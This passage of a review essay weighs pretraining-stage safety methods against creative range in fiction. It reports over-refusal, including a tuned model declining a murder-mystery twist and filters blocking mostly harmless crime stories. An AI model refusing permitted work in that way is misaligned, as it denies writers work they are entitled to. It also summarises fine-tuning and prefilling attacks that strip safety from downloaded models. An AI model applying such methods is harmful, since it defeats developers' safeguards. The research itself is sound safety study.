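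In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed smaller pieces of text. A harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They hid the medical tokens in each document, kept the rest, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

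An unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. When filtering removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth. The effect of filtering grew with model size. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

Filtering works well here, although training only on safe pages made SafeLM's predecessors less safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because filtering is better at limiting what a model knows than what it is inclined to do. Precise scientific facts appear in few documents, and a model that never reads those documents can't easily work the facts out. Abuse and willingness to help with a crime don't depend on particular facts, and a model may need examples of harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it.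 This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

### Checking the text as it goes along

The same fact can be both useful and dangerous. "Drug B can cause heart failure" warns patients, but the same fact can be written as advice for a poisoner, "to cause heart failure, use drug B." Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond Safe Data* by creating a world of invented drugs and training models with 135 million parameters on text about it.

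Models trained without any of the advice for poisoners could still work it out from the warnings. An attacker who supplied the opening of an answer got harmful advice 30.6% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning the models gave it 43.2% of the time. Rewriting the advice as warnings was even less effective, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%, partly because the removed text included information about side effects.

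Li, Tang and colleagues instead insert regular safety checks, which they call reflections, into the pretraining text. They divide each document into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each passage as safe or unsafe, and they insert the label right after the passage. An unsafe label also names the type of harm, and the document ends there. The model therefore learns to write a passage, judge it, and stop if it judges the passage unsafe. In the artificial world, reflections reduced the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75% accuracy on legitimate questions.

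The researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text with reflections, then tuned it on answers containing the same kind of checks. It recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model that had learned to make the checks only in post-training. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the first model complied with 7% of harmful requests, while SafeLM complied with more than 75%. SafeLM's resistance to harmless fine-tuning therefore doesn't protect it from someone trying to make it dangerous.

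But the 7% depended on the company keeping control of the model. Li and colleagues had mixed some of the original tuning examples into the attacker's data and started each answer with the marker that opens a safety check. Without these precautions, the rate rose to 79.5%, and even harmless fine-tuning raised it from zero to about 21%. Reflections may therefore suit a hosted service, but they offer little protection once anyone can download the model. They could also be awkward for fiction, because violence counts as a harm and the model might stop writing partway through a murder scene.

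### What leading developers use

All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The table shows how large the models were, what further training they received, and whether a leading developer has reported using the method.

| Method | Largest model tested | Training after pretraining | Reported use by a leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad labels | 124 million parameters | No assistant training | Google, on part of the data for PaLM 2 |
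| Rewriting, refusals and warning markers | 1.7 billion | Instruction and safety tuning | None known |
| Text about well-behaved AI | 6.9 billion | SFT and DPO with safety examples | None known |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 6.9 billion | No instruction tuning for the largest models | Basic filtering is common |
| Safety reflections | 4 billion | SFT with matching reflections | None known |

Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic safety filtering of their pretraining data. But O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none of the companies that mentioned filtering harmful content had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. OpenAI partly credits pretraining data for Astra's alignment, so it evidently thinks work at this stage can do more than remove dangerous facts.

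Developers may be able to make an existing model safer without the cost of repeating pretraining. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM to correct an ordinary model of the same size, token by token, as it wrote answers to safety prompts. Fine-tuning on mathematics then raised the corrected model's attack success rate by 5 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points after safety post-training alone. The corrected model also scored 48.2% on tests of general ability, compared with 27.4% for SafeLM.

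Post-training is harder to avoid, because a public assistant has to follow instructions and none of these methods teaches a base model to do that. SafeLM, the models trained on text about AI, and the models with reflections also all had safety examples in their later tuning, so the researchers haven't shown that a developer could leave those examples out and still have a safe assistant.

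## Whether safer base models would keep their creativity

The case for improving base models instead of accepting the creative cost has four premises:

1. Developers can build much of a model's safety into pretraining.
2. A model made safe in this way needs less tuning afterwards.
3. Less tuning leaves a model more creative.
4. Safety pretraining has no serious cost of its own.

The first premise has the best support, at least in small models. SafeLM's base model was much safer than an ordinary one, and most of the added safety remained after fine-tuning on harmless data. But if any of the other three premises is false, a safer base model could still become a dull assistant.

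### How much tuning would remain

A public assistant would still need instruction tuning, so any creativity preserved would have to come from leaving out the safety examples. *Safety Pretraining* used those examples to tune every model, including the one with ordinary pretraining, so that SafeLM would be compared with a strong baseline. That was a fair test of whether safety pretraining adds anything to safety tuning, but it leaves no figure for a SafeLM tuned only to follow instructions.

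Some indirect evidence suggests that fewer safety examples would be enough. Guo and colleagues needed only ten to fifty to restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened, though their model had already been through full safety training. A base model as safe as SafeLM's might need a similarly small number. But if a few dozen examples can have this effect, developers may be able to use fewer with ordinary base models too, and safety pretraining would then have less of an advantage.

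### Whether the variety would come back

Dropping safety examples helps creativity only if those examples narrow what a model writes. They made up about a tenth of SafeLM's instruction-tuning data, so removing nearly all of them would leave the other nine-tenths, along with any preference tuning that followed. The evidence from stories points more to preference tuning than to safety examples as the cause of sameness. Some of the sameness may also come from pretraining, since Fortier and colleagues found that base models repeatedly use a few metaphors when a prompt makes them write like an assistant.

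Safety pretraining might strengthen those favourites. SafeLM's training text includes about 100 billion tokens of web pages rewritten by Llama 3.1 8B, a tuned assistant. Language models also generated the refusals and moral lessons in the training text. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3's base model needed less prompting than the others to become repetitive, and suggested that its pretraining data might have included more assistant-like text. If that is the reason, a base model trained on AI-written lessons could sound like an assistant before any tuning.

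### The low scores of a safe model

Shang and colleagues found what looks like a large drawback of safety pretraining. They used SafeLM to correct an ordinary model, SmolLM2, through a kind of distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the predictions of another, the teacher. They compared SafeLM with SmolLM2 after giving both the same instruction and safety tuning, then fine-tuned both on school mathematics problems. The general score in the table is the average accuracy on four tests given before the mathematics training.

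| Model | Attack success before mathematics training | Attack success after | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
| SmolLM2, safety tuning only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2, corrected by SafeLM on its own answers | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
| SmolLM2, trained on answers that SafeLM wrote | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |

SafeLM kept its safety far better than the others, but its general score was very low. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice, with four, five and two options. Someone who guessed on those three and got every mathematics problem wrong would average about 24%.

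Safety pretraining doesn't seem to have caused the gap between 27% and 48%, although Shang and colleagues present it as a trade-off. SmolLM2 isn't the right baseline because it came from a different pretraining run. *Safety Pretraining* reports scores for a better one, a model trained the same way as the safety version but on ordinary web text. On the same four tests, that model averages 27.7%, and the version trained with rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons averages 28.5%. SmolLM2 probably does better because of how long its developers trained it or what other text they used. None of these tests involves writing a story, so the scores are weak evidence about creativity in either direction.

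As SmolLM2 writes an answer, SafeLM calculates at each token how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. Training then reduces the total difference between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\ell=\sum_{l}\sum_{v}p_l(v)\log\frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

Here l is the position in the answer, v is a possible token, p is the student's probability for that token, and q is SafeLM's. Suppose a user asks for a bomb recipe, and the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, while SafeLM gives the reverse. That position adds 1.76 to the total. It would add nothing if the two models gave the same probabilities. The student also trains on ordinary instruction and safety examples, which have a weight of 0.3, while the corrections have a weight of 0.7.

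The student model has to generate the answers itself. When Shang and colleagues trained it on SafeLM's answers instead, its safety wore off as much as it did with safety tuning alone. Their explanation is that a student trained only on a teacher's good answers never gets its own mistakes corrected.

This strengthens the practical case for safer base models, because one group could do safety pretraining once and other developers could transfer part of the benefit to more capable models. The method also worked on two larger Llama models. After the mathematics training, attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 11.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% after safety tuning alone, and its general score was slightly higher.

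But distillation is a form of post-training, and the students still received safety examples. Distillation recovers general ability, but this doesn't show that a developer could do less tuning. The protection is also weaker than SafeLM's. When a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the SmolLM2 student was no safer than the model with safety tuning alone, while SafeLM complied with only 23.2% of harmful requests.

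Distillation could also reduce variety. The formula penalises a student heavily for writing what SafeLM wouldn't write, but only lightly for always giving the same answer when SafeLM might give several. If SafeLM is equally likely to give either of two refusals, a student that always uses the same one adds only 0.69 to the total. Repetitive refusals do little harm, but nobody has checked whether the student also becomes repetitive when it writes stories.

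### What filters take away

A model can't learn to write about war or desire from text that a filter has removed. The developers of C4, a large public collection of web pages, used an early filter that dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscene words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined 100,000 of the excluded pages and sorted them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages belonged to largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The filter was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation, including the words "gay" and "lesbian", than mentions of race or ethnicity. A model trained on the remaining pages would have less text by and about gay people to learn from, which is a loss for anyone who wants to use it to write a convincing gay character.

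In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues studied a newer kind of filter, a classifier that scores each document's toxicity from 0 to 1. Books in the collection they examined contained substantially more profanity, toxicity and sexual content than other sources, but a second classifier, meant to recognise good text, rated them highly. A toxicity filter will therefore remove a good deal of literature along with the abuse.

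To measure the effects, the researchers trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Their strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of C4. It made the models less likely to produce toxic text but lowered their average score on question-answering tests by 2.7%. In a separate experiment, leaving out books, which made up only 7% of another collection, lowered the average by the same amount and was among the most effective ways to reduce toxic output.

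Quality filters can hurt performance too. Longpre and colleagues found that removing the documents that looked least like Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites improved most test scores but lowered scores on questions about books, by 6.7% at the strictest setting. They tested question answering rather than writing, and some of the loss may come from having less text to learn from.

These filters are old, but screening fiction is still common, even among researchers who want more varied stories. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes training two models further on 18 million tokens of novels and stories, chosen to make the models' fiction more diverse. The researchers first screened the books for toxicity.

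### A war novel and a murderer's confession

The newer pretraining methods would differ greatly in how they treat dark fiction. In Erich Maria Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front*, a young German soldier stabs a Frenchman in a shell hole and has to watch him die. In Edgar Allan Poe's "The Tell-Tale Heart", a murderer insists he is sane while describing how carefully he killed an old man.

SafeLM's scoring rules give a page 1 point for a mention of alcohol or a mild romantic situation, 3 for moderate violence, and 4 for slurs or detailed references to illegal activities. Remarque's novel would probably score at least 3 and be rewritten. Poe's story would perhaps score 4 and be turned into a refusal. Under the rewriting instructions, the new text is for middle-school pupils and should explain each sensitive idea.

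Either treatment would ruin Poe's story, which depends on sentences that the reader shouldn't trust and in which Poe never explains that murder is wrong. Five of the seven rewriting prompts printed in *Safety Pretraining* also call for a constructive, reassuring or uplifting ending. Researchers have found that tuned models over-explain their themes and tie up loose ends. A developer who applied these prompts to a library of fiction would teach the same habits in pretraining.

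SafeLM applied the rules to web pages, most of them educational, and not to novels. It also kept some unsafe passages, with warning markers, so a model trained on the full recipe could still learn from part of the original text. But SafeBeam steers the model's output away from such passages, so the model might have learned how war novels are written and still avoid writing one.

The labels that Korbak and colleagues tested do less harm to fiction, because the model is still trained on the whole book. A request that starts with the "good" marker might produce soldiers who never swear, but a developer could leave the marker out for an adult who wants realistic dialogue. The drawback is that anyone who downloads the model can leave it out too.

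Filtering for dangerous knowledge would barely affect either work. O'Brien and colleagues searched for technical terms in biology, which are unlikely to appear in writing set in a trench or an old man's bedroom. The filter might remove a thriller about an engineered virus from the training data, but such a plot doesn't need a usable laboratory protocol. A narrow filter for technical knowledge therefore seems much less harmful to fiction than broad rules about what is suitable for children.

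### Reasons to keep ugly text

Removing offensive material may not even be the best way to make a model polite. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on the same clean web text. They mixed in different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total.

Their reasoning starts with how a model stores ideas. A concept such as toxicity roughly corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so the directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

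$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\left|v_i\cdot v_j\right|$$

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity and anger lay at 60 degrees to each other, the overlap would be 0.5, and pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it half a unit away from anger. In a tiny artificial model, entanglement fell as a rare concept appeared more often in the training data. If the same holds for language, a model that has read more abuse should represent it more separately, and a developer should be able to suppress it with less damage to everything else.

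The researchers tested this by steering, or shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests, along with the model's average error in predicting ordinary web text. Lower is better in both columns.

| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 2.60 |
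| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 2.63 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text much better. Strong steering removed almost all of its toxicity but made its predictions much worse. Toxicity under steering was lowest with about 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that.

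The 4chan text also made DPO more effective, with toxicity after tuning at 27.45 compared with 38.86 without it, but it hardly helped SFT. An automated attack designed to draw out harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time against the steered model trained with 4chan text and 46% of the time against the steered clean model. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80% of the time against both, so training on abusive text protects a model only if a developer then uses what the model has learned.

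Li and colleagues did not measure creativity, and 4chan posts are a poor substitute for literary fiction such as Remarque's. But their results are consistent with SafeLM's, where training only on the safest pages made the model less safe. Both results give developers a safety reason to keep dark text in the training data, which a novelist would also want. Steering has another advantage for fiction because a developer can change its strength without retraining, and might turn it off entirely for a villain's dialogue.

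### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured the creative writing of a safety-pretrained model, so the central claim that building safety into the base model would give people a more creative assistant is untested.

The closest evidence comes from Korbak and colleagues, who took 2,048 short samples from each of their models and measured how evenly the words were spread. Word variety fell in the model trained with labels and fell less in the one trained on filtered text, but it didn't collapse in either. The models were very small and wrote without a prompt. A model that stops using insults will also use fewer different words, so the drop doesn't show that its plots would be duller.

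A proper test would extend the comparison of models tuned with and without safety examples to both kinds of pretraining, which makes four models:

| Pretraining | Instruction and preference tuning only | The same, with safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary assistant | Today's approach |
| With safety material | Proposed approach | SafeLM's approach |

All four should receive the same number of tuning examples. The proposed approach succeeds if it is about as safe as today's approach and produces more varied stories of at least equal quality. If it is much less safe, developers still need the safety examples. If the ordinary assistant produces no more varied stories than today's approach, the safety examples weren't reducing variety. If the proposed approach produces worse writing than the ordinary assistant, safety pretraining itself harms creative writing.

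A test of whether safer base models keep their creativity should use models pretrained on plenty of novels. SafeLM was pretrained mainly on educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and AI-written text, which are poor material for learning to write fiction. The models should also be large enough to write a coherent story, and most of the sizes researchers have used so far are too small.

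Each model should write many stories on both harmless and dark subjects, and human readers should judge them, as in a test of safety tuning alone. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) already measures the variety and quality of short stories alongside attack success rates, though it relies on an AI judge for quality. The safety tests should include a round of harmless fine-tuning, since lasting safety is the main advantage claimed for pretraining.

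This needn't take four full pretraining runs. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit by adding text about well-behaved AI in the last tenth of pretraining, so researchers could train one model most of the way and then split it into two versions. A cheaper first test would be to ask each of Tice and colleagues' own four models for a few thousand stories, which would show whether that kind of safety material changes a model's fiction.

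## Keeping the base model and putting safeguards around it

A developer can also leave an ordinary base model unchanged and add safeguards around it. A prompt can show the model how to behave, a tuned model can write part of the text, and a filter can block dangerous requests or answers. None of these changes the base model's weights, so it keeps its creative range, though the safeguards may prevent users from reaching it.

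### Three examples and some instructions

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much tuning changes a model's output. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the same text so far and ranked the tokens it might write next. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that tuning had made much more likely were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings.

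This may understate what tuning does to fiction, because the base model was predicting each token from text the tuned model had already written. In a 300-token story, about 23 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three predictions, and any of them could change the plot.

If tuning mostly teaches a manner of answering, a prompt might teach it too. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, places a prompt of about 670 words before each request. The prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three sample exchanges. In one, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole some money, and the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. Askell and colleagues' earlier prompt was much longer but contained no refusals.

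The table shows scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT judged safety on 200 harmful ones.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base with a plain template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B, base with URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B, base with URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 4.36 | 4.75 |
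| Llama 2 70B, base with a plain template | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 70B, base with URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B, tuned | 4.50 | 5.00 |

Adding five more examples to the prompt, one of them about safety, raised the small Llama model's safety score to 4.97 but made its answers slightly less helpful. The prompt also avoided some unnecessary refusals. The tuned 70B model, for example, refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, and Lin and colleagues say URIAL balanced helpfulness and safety more flexibly.

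These models date from 2023, and Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and agents, though a novelist may not need those. A bigger drawback is that a prompt that works on one model can fail on another. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) reports that the base version of OLMo began treating harmless questions as unsafe when given Lin and colleagues' prompt, and that it averaged 16.2 on 11 standard tests, compared with 28.9 without the prompt. The safety scores also come from 200 fixed requests, so they don't show how well the prompt would work with millions of users, some of them determined to cause harm.

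The prompt could also bring back sameness, as four words of assistant-style courtesy did in Fortier and colleagues' tests. URIAL's sample answers are much longer and tend to have a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. Lin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the stories became repetitive, because they always took the most likely token, which gives the same answer every time. But a writer can replace a prompt far more easily than a developer can retrain a model. Three strange and very different stories would probably be better examples for fiction than three polite answers, although they would teach the model nothing about safety.

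### Two models writing one sentence

Another approach runs a base model and a tuned model together, with a rule for which one writes each word. Fei and colleagues let a large base model write until its most likely next token has a probability below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small tuned model then supplies a word, and the base model continues. The tuned model writes only about 10% of the text. Fei and colleagues report that this greatly improved the base model's safety and made its answers about as good as a large tuned model's, with GPT-4o as the judge.

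Points where the base model is uncertain were chosen because that is where base and tuned models disagree. In one test, the two models disagreed more than 90% of the time when the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* uses the same signal for the opposite purpose. Its method, BACo, gives the uncertain words to the base model, because many continuations are plausible there and the base model will vary its choice. The best version works as follows:

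1. The tuned model writes the first token.
2. Before each new word, the program checks the tuned model's most likely next token. If it is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model writes it.
3. Otherwise, the program checks the probability of the base model's most likely token. If it is below a threshold γ, the base model writes the word. If not, the tuned model does.
4. Whichever model starts a word also finishes it.
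5. The text ends only when an ending is the tuned model's most likely next step.

Suppose γ is 0.3 and someone asks for a story about a girl and her dog. With invented probabilities, the first sentence might develop like this:

| Next word | Base model's highest probability | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Lily | Not needed | Tuned model |
| followed | 0.18 | Base model |
| her | 0.55 | Tuned model |
| dog | 0.62 | Tuned model |
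| into | 0.41 | Tuned model |
| the | 0.70 | Tuned model |
| quarry | 0.12 | Base model |
| (full stop) | Not needed | Tuned model |

The base model writes only two of the seven words, but those two make this story different from one in which Lily takes her dog to the park. Raising γ increases the share of the text that the base model writes, and when γ is 0, the tuned model writes everything.

To compare BACo with other methods, the researchers varied settings such as γ and plotted how much diversity each method achieved at each level of quality. They called the area under this curve coverage:

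$$\text{Coverage}=\int_0^1 d(q)\,dq$$

Here q is quality and d(q) is the diversity at that quality, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Across three sets of tasks and 22 pairs of measures, BACo scored an average of 0.403, compared with 0.261 for the method from *Nudging* and 0.186 for the tuned model alone at various temperatures.

The advantage was much smaller for long stories, where BACo scored 0.271, *Nudging*'s method 0.199 and the tuned model 0.194. The paper says BACo outperformed every rival there too, but *Nudging*'s method did better when only measures of meaning counted, with 0.194 against 0.174. The researchers also calculated each method's share of the best available trade-off between quality and diversity. For long stories, BACo accounted for 20% and the tuned model alone for 44%.

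Four students with a background in language models compared shorter outputs. They picked one of BACo's as the most creative for 79.6% of the prompts in one set and 61.8% in another. The researchers had adjusted both BACo and the tuned model until their automatic quality scores were similar, so the students weren't comparing BACo with an ordinary assistant. In a printed example, the tuned model's temperature was 1.45, and two of its three emails broke down into gibberish. The researchers also told the students that if one group contained too much gibberish to judge, they should choose the other as more diverse. The results show that BACo is a better way to add variety than a very high temperature, which is a weak baseline.

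*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) later compared BACo with ordinary tuned models on stories. Each pair in the table gives the tuned model's number first, then BACo's. Higher is better throughout.

| Model | Diversity by embeddings | Diversity of plot structure | Writing quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.309 / 0.255 | 0.366 / 0.374 | 5.93 / 5.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.290 / 0.348 | 0.442 / 0.476 | 6.17 / 6.47 |
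| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.250 / 0.259 | 0.416 / 0.370 | 5.84 / 6.17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.399 / 0.265 | 0.453 / 0.395 | 6.56 / 6.86 |

BACo improved each kind of diversity for only two of the four models, and on Qwen3 it reduced both. An AI judge estimated the differences in plot, and a reward model scored the quality. Sahu and colleagues were also promoting a successor to BACo, so they had a reason to look for BACo's weaknesses. Even so, the results are too mixed to show that combined decoding reliably restores variety to fiction.

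BACo's effect on safety is even less certain. If refusals and warnings tend to start where the base model is unsure, BACo lets the base model, which is less likely to refuse, write the text at some of those points. Having the tuned model write the first token offers some protection, since tuning matters most early in an answer. But BACo's tests covered diversity and quality, not safety, and the paper recommends using it with standard content filters.

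*Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about safety. It tests many ways of combining the base, SFT and fully tuned versions of one model. One benchmark, CocoNot, checks whether a model declines requests that it should decline, including some that are merely impossible to answer. The base model scored 11.9 and the fully tuned model 53.1. Merging the models' probabilities at every token scored 16.7, while a program that picked one model to write the whole answer scored 57.6. Merging a tuned model with others at every token can therefore remove most of its tendency to decline such requests, but choosing a suitable model for each request can preserve it.

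In Feng and colleagues' own method, a small model chooses which model writes each passage of about 50 tokens, except that the fully tuned model always writes the first and last. On a test of variety in film reviews, this method scored 14.14, slightly above the base model's 13.76 and far above the fully tuned model's 0.93. On a poetry test, it scored 70.9, below the tuned model's 77.7 but far above the base model's 24.6.

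With two models to run, BACo took 22.9 seconds per answer on one advanced chip, compared with 9.8 for the tuned model alone, and used almost twice as much memory. It had not been optimised for speed. A novelist might accept an extra 13 seconds for a better paragraph, but a company serving a billion people would care more about the cost.

### What a filter stops

A classifier used as a filter scores how likely a text is to be harmful and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. An input filter checks the user's request, and an output filter checks the model's answer. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

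Suppose people make a million story requests and 1,000 of them are harmful. A filter that detects 95% of harmful requests and gives a false alarm for 1% of harmless ones stops 950 harmful requests. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, s the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

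$$\frac{hs}{hs+(1-h)f}=\frac{950}{950+9{,}990}\approx 8.7\%$$

More than nine in ten of the blocked users wanted an ordinary story. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for even half of the blocked requests to be harmful.

The filter also misses 50 harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues measured refusal rates of 48% for base models and 90% for chat models. At those rates, a base model would comply with 26 of the 50 requests and a tuned model with 5. The difference could be smaller, because requests that get past a filter may also get past a tuned model's refusals, but a base model still needs a better filter than a tuned model does.

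A second check can reduce false alarms. If a slower classifier reviewed the 10,940 blocked requests and confirmed 95% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, the two classifiers together would block about 900 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. Compared with the first classifier alone, they would let through nearly 9,000 more harmless stories and about 50 more harmful requests. Anthropic has built a two-stage system of this general kind, in which a simple classifier first reads the model's internal activity and a combination of classifiers then makes the second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this system was the most robust and efficient of the four compared, with acceptable refusal rates on real traffic.

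An average false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for people who write about certain subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper, reports false alarms on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general knowledge test but 26% of those in a much harder test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. If fiction showed a similar gap, a filter checking a million harmless texts might block 26% of the 30,000 that were crime stories and only 0.23% of the rest. Its overall false alarm rate would still be 1%, but crime writers would find it close to unusable.

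Fiction is also hard to classify, and a larger model may not solve the problem. A threat in a villain's dialogue can use the same words as a real threat. The narrator of "The Tell-Tale Heart" defends a murder, and a reader has to understand the whole story to see that Poe doesn't. A filter that reads one chapter at a time may find only cruelty, even if the author condemns that cruelty over the course of the novel. A developer also can't exempt everything labelled as fiction, because a detective story can contain a working recipe for poison. Judging the recipe requires some knowledge of chemistry as well as literature.

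An output filter seems better suited to fiction than an input filter. It can check whether a story about a poisoner contains usable instructions, which the request doesn't show. The system can also discard a blocked draft and ask the model for another without involving the user. Retrying should work better with a base model than with a tuned model that keeps writing the same story, but it won't help if the filter is reacting to the story's subject.

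Filters also can't replace a harmful reply with a good one. This matters most for users in distress, who still need a supportive reply after a filter stops the base model from encouraging their despair. A company could send those conversations to a tuned model and use the base model for fiction, as long as it could tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

### Who should have the base model

All of these safeguards work only if the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can use the model without the prompt, the tuned partner or the filter. Developers can release the weights to everyone, let selected people use the model, or keep it to themselves.

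| Access | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Any writer with suitable equipment can use and study the model | Outside safeguards are optional, and the developer can't take the weights back |
| Vetted users on the developer's servers | Writers and researchers can use the model while filters and monitoring stay in place | The developer decides who counts as a serious writer, and few people benefit |
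| No outside access | Outsiders can't misuse the base model directly | Outsiders can't write with it or measure what tuning has changed |

Several developers have published base models. Meta released base versions of Llama 3.1 with up to 405 billion parameters in 2024, and the Allen Institute publishes the base versions of OLMo. Other releases include only the tuned versions. Sahu and colleagues could not test BACo on Qwen3 32B because Alibaba had not released its base version. OpenAI released only tuned versions of its gpt-oss models in 2025.

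OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their leading models as finished assistants, and none of them appears to sell public access to the base versions. OpenAI gave some outside researchers access to the base version of GPT-4. The companies probably limit access partly for safety and partly because a strong base model would give competitors a good starting point for their own products.

If a company publishes the tuned weights, withholding the base version adds less safety than it might seem, because further fine-tuning can undo much of the safety training. For downloadable models, filtering dangerous science out of the pretraining data offers more lasting protection.

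Vetted access fits researchers better than writers. A university can vouch for a scientist, but a first-time novelist has no institution to vouch for her, and requiring published books would exclude the writers who most need help. Vetting would, however, justify a looser filter. If only 10 in a million requests from approved writers were harmful, the original filter would stop nine or ten of them and block about 10,000 harmless ones. Few developers would accept blocking that many harmless requests unless the ten harmful ones could do enormous damage.

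A company could also let the public use a base model without releasing its weights. It could run combined decoding on its own servers, filter the output, and let users adjust how much the base model writes. The base model wouldn't have to be the company's most powerful one, because novelists don't need a model that can find security flaws. A smaller model that writes well and has little dangerous knowledge would produce less text that the filter has to block.

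## Tuning that costs less creativity

Some researchers think developers don't have to choose between creativity and safety, because changes to post-training can preserve more of the variety in a model's writing. If a tuned model can write more varied stories and still refuse the same harmful requests, it didn't need to lose that variety to refuse them. The easiest changes involve only the prompt, while others alter the training or the written rules about what a model may produce.

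### Asking for several stories at once

Thennal D K and Hatzel found that the most familiar remedies, raising the temperature and telling a model to write something different, barely helped.

Jang and colleagues explain why temperature has little effect. They told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it chose A in all 200 trials. On some tasks of this kind, the model's first choice was more than a million times as likely as its second. At those odds, a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2. But when the researchers asked the model to state the probabilities instead of choosing, it gave 0.70 and 0.30, so tuning had left its knowledge of the alternatives intact.

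Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, uses that knowledge. Someone who wants a story about a bear asks the model for five, each with a probability. To get stranger ones, she can ask for stories with probabilities below 0.10. She or a program then draws one, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities. If these were 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, a proportional draw would pick the first story 40% of the time.

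Zhang and colleagues explain that the most likely response depends on the kind of prompt. The most likely response to "write a story" is the most typical story, while the most likely response to a request for stories with probabilities is a spread of stories closer to what the base model learned. In one example, an ordinary prompt for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three versions in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

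On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much embedding diversity as an ordinary prompt. Zhang and colleagues also tracked one 70-billion-parameter model through training. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4%. After DPO, the model kept less than a quarter of that diversity with an ordinary prompt and about two-thirds with verbalized sampling.

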